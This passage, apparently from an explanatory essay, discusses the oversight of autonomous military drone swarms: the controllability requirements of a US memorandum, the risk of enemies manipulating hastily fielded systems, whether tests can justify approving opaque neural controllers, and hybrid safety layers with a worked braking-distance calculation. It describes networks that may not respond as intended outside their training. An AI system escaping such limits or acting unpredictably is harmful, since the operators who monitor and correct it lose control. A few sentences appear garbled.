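NSPM-11 also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance even outside the intended conditions. None of the four definitions requires anyone to be able to read the controller. For a swarm, controllability depends heavily on communication, because an operator cannot monitor or correct drones that are out of contact. The memorandum orders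 standard methods for testing and verifying AI, which are due for internal review by early October 2026.

The same memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which worries some in Congress. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports on a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to the defence secretary. Gallego (2026) asks how the new directive will prevent autonomous weapons from firing on US troops, and warns that enemies could trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Manipulation is especially relevant to swarms, since a false message accepted by one drone may affect the others.

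*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should also cover software that assigns targets to many drones, because people still tend to read it as a rule about the individual drone or missile. A review of single drones would miss such software. But a swarm may have no separate software for assigning targets, because the choice of target can result from messages between the drones. Reviewers would then have to test the drones together.

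### Whether test evidence is enough for an opaque controller

One view is that approvers can accept a controller nobody can interpret if it has passed enough tests. Its supporters can point out that people make mistakes when they read controllers, and that even a swarm with readable controllers has to be tested to show how the group behaves. The directive also allows for some failures, since it defines minimising them as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, which tests can measure. CSIS argues against waiting because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in combat. It says the United States should experiment in its own exercises and systematically evaluate how the systems behave and where they fail.

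The opposing view is that tests cover only the conditions someone thought to try. Even a lamp can make a network's output depend on untested weights, and an enemy will look for such conditions. Reading a controller also helps an inspector decide what to test, and helps investigators find the cause of an accident. If the controller is a network, engineers may have to retrain it to correct the fault, which would invalidate the earlier tests.

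The disagreement depends largely on how well the tests represent the place where the swarm will work. In a closed warehouse with a fixed number of robots, a tester can reproduce most of what will happen, so a long record of trials is good evidence for any controller. On a battlefield, the enemy chooses some of the conditions, so a clean record is much weaker evidence about the next mission. Test evidence alone is then too weak for any controller that decides where to fly and what to attack, although an inspector has a better chance of finding the dangerous conditions beforehand if the controller is readable.

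The choice also depends on how much harm a failure could do. An approver can accept an opaque controller and correct it afterwards if the worst outcome is a late delivery. But if the swarm could attack the wrong people, the approver needs a limit that holds even when the controller does something nobody expected.

### A learned part inside fixed limits

Hybrid controllers offer such limits without giving up learning. In the simplest kind, a layer of ordinary software between the network and the motors passes on the network's command only if it would keep the robot within its limits.

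To keep a drone inside an assigned area, the layer has to start braking while there is still room to stop. The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

where *v* is the speed towards the boundary, *t* the delay before braking starts, *a* the deceleration and *e* the largest error in the drone's position. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and an error of 3 m, the drone needs 3 + 22.5 + 3 = 28.5 m. An engineer can verify this rule without knowing anything about the network.

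The rule also limits performance. In a square area 500 m across, drones cannot fly towards the boundary at full speed within 28.5 m of the edge, a strip that makes up more than a fifth of the total area. A better position sensor or stronger brakes would recover some of that space. The guarantee still depends on the figures being right. If an enemy jams the positioning signal, the position error may grow far beyond 3 m, so the layer needs a fallback such as the recovery supervisor of Burns and colleagues.

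A second kind of hybrid limits the network's choices, as in IDEA and in Díez and Aznar's controller, or uses learning for only one skill, as Shtossel and Kaminka did. Kegeleirs and Birattari also list several methods that, like Nata, combine evolution with modular design.

Hunt suggests adding readable settings to an opaque controller. Each setting is a number from 0 to 1 for a trait such as boldness, and the network receives it as an extra input. A setting can also vary with circumstances:

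τ = τ₀ + β(*c* − *c̄*)

Here τ₀ is the normal value, *c* is a cue such as battery charge, *c̄* is its expected value and β is the strength of the response. With a normal activity of 0.6 and β = 1, a robot whose battery is at 30% when 50% was expected would lower its activity to 0.4. The two weights that Mason and Hauert fed into their network worked in much the same way. Such a setting makes a swarm easier to adjust, but it can't replace an enforced limit, because the network may not respond to it as the designer intended in conditions outside its training.

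Hybrids can go wrong when their hand-designed and automatically designed parts interact badly. Adding a protective layer that the search had not included made Kraus and Kuckling's robots worse at gathering, and some of Kaiser and Hamann's swarms came to rely on their protective layer. The search should therefore run with the layer in place, and testers should record how often it intervenes.

A layer on each robot can enforce only rules that the robot can check. The cloakroom rule allows at most one robot in the amber strip, which a robot cannot check if it cannot detect the others. The designer can instead require every robot to stay out of both the amber strip and the red zone. Any robot that knows its own position can follow this stricter rule, and if they all do, the limit on the amber strip holds too. However, this puts 23% of the floor off limits, about twice as much as the red zone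 alone.
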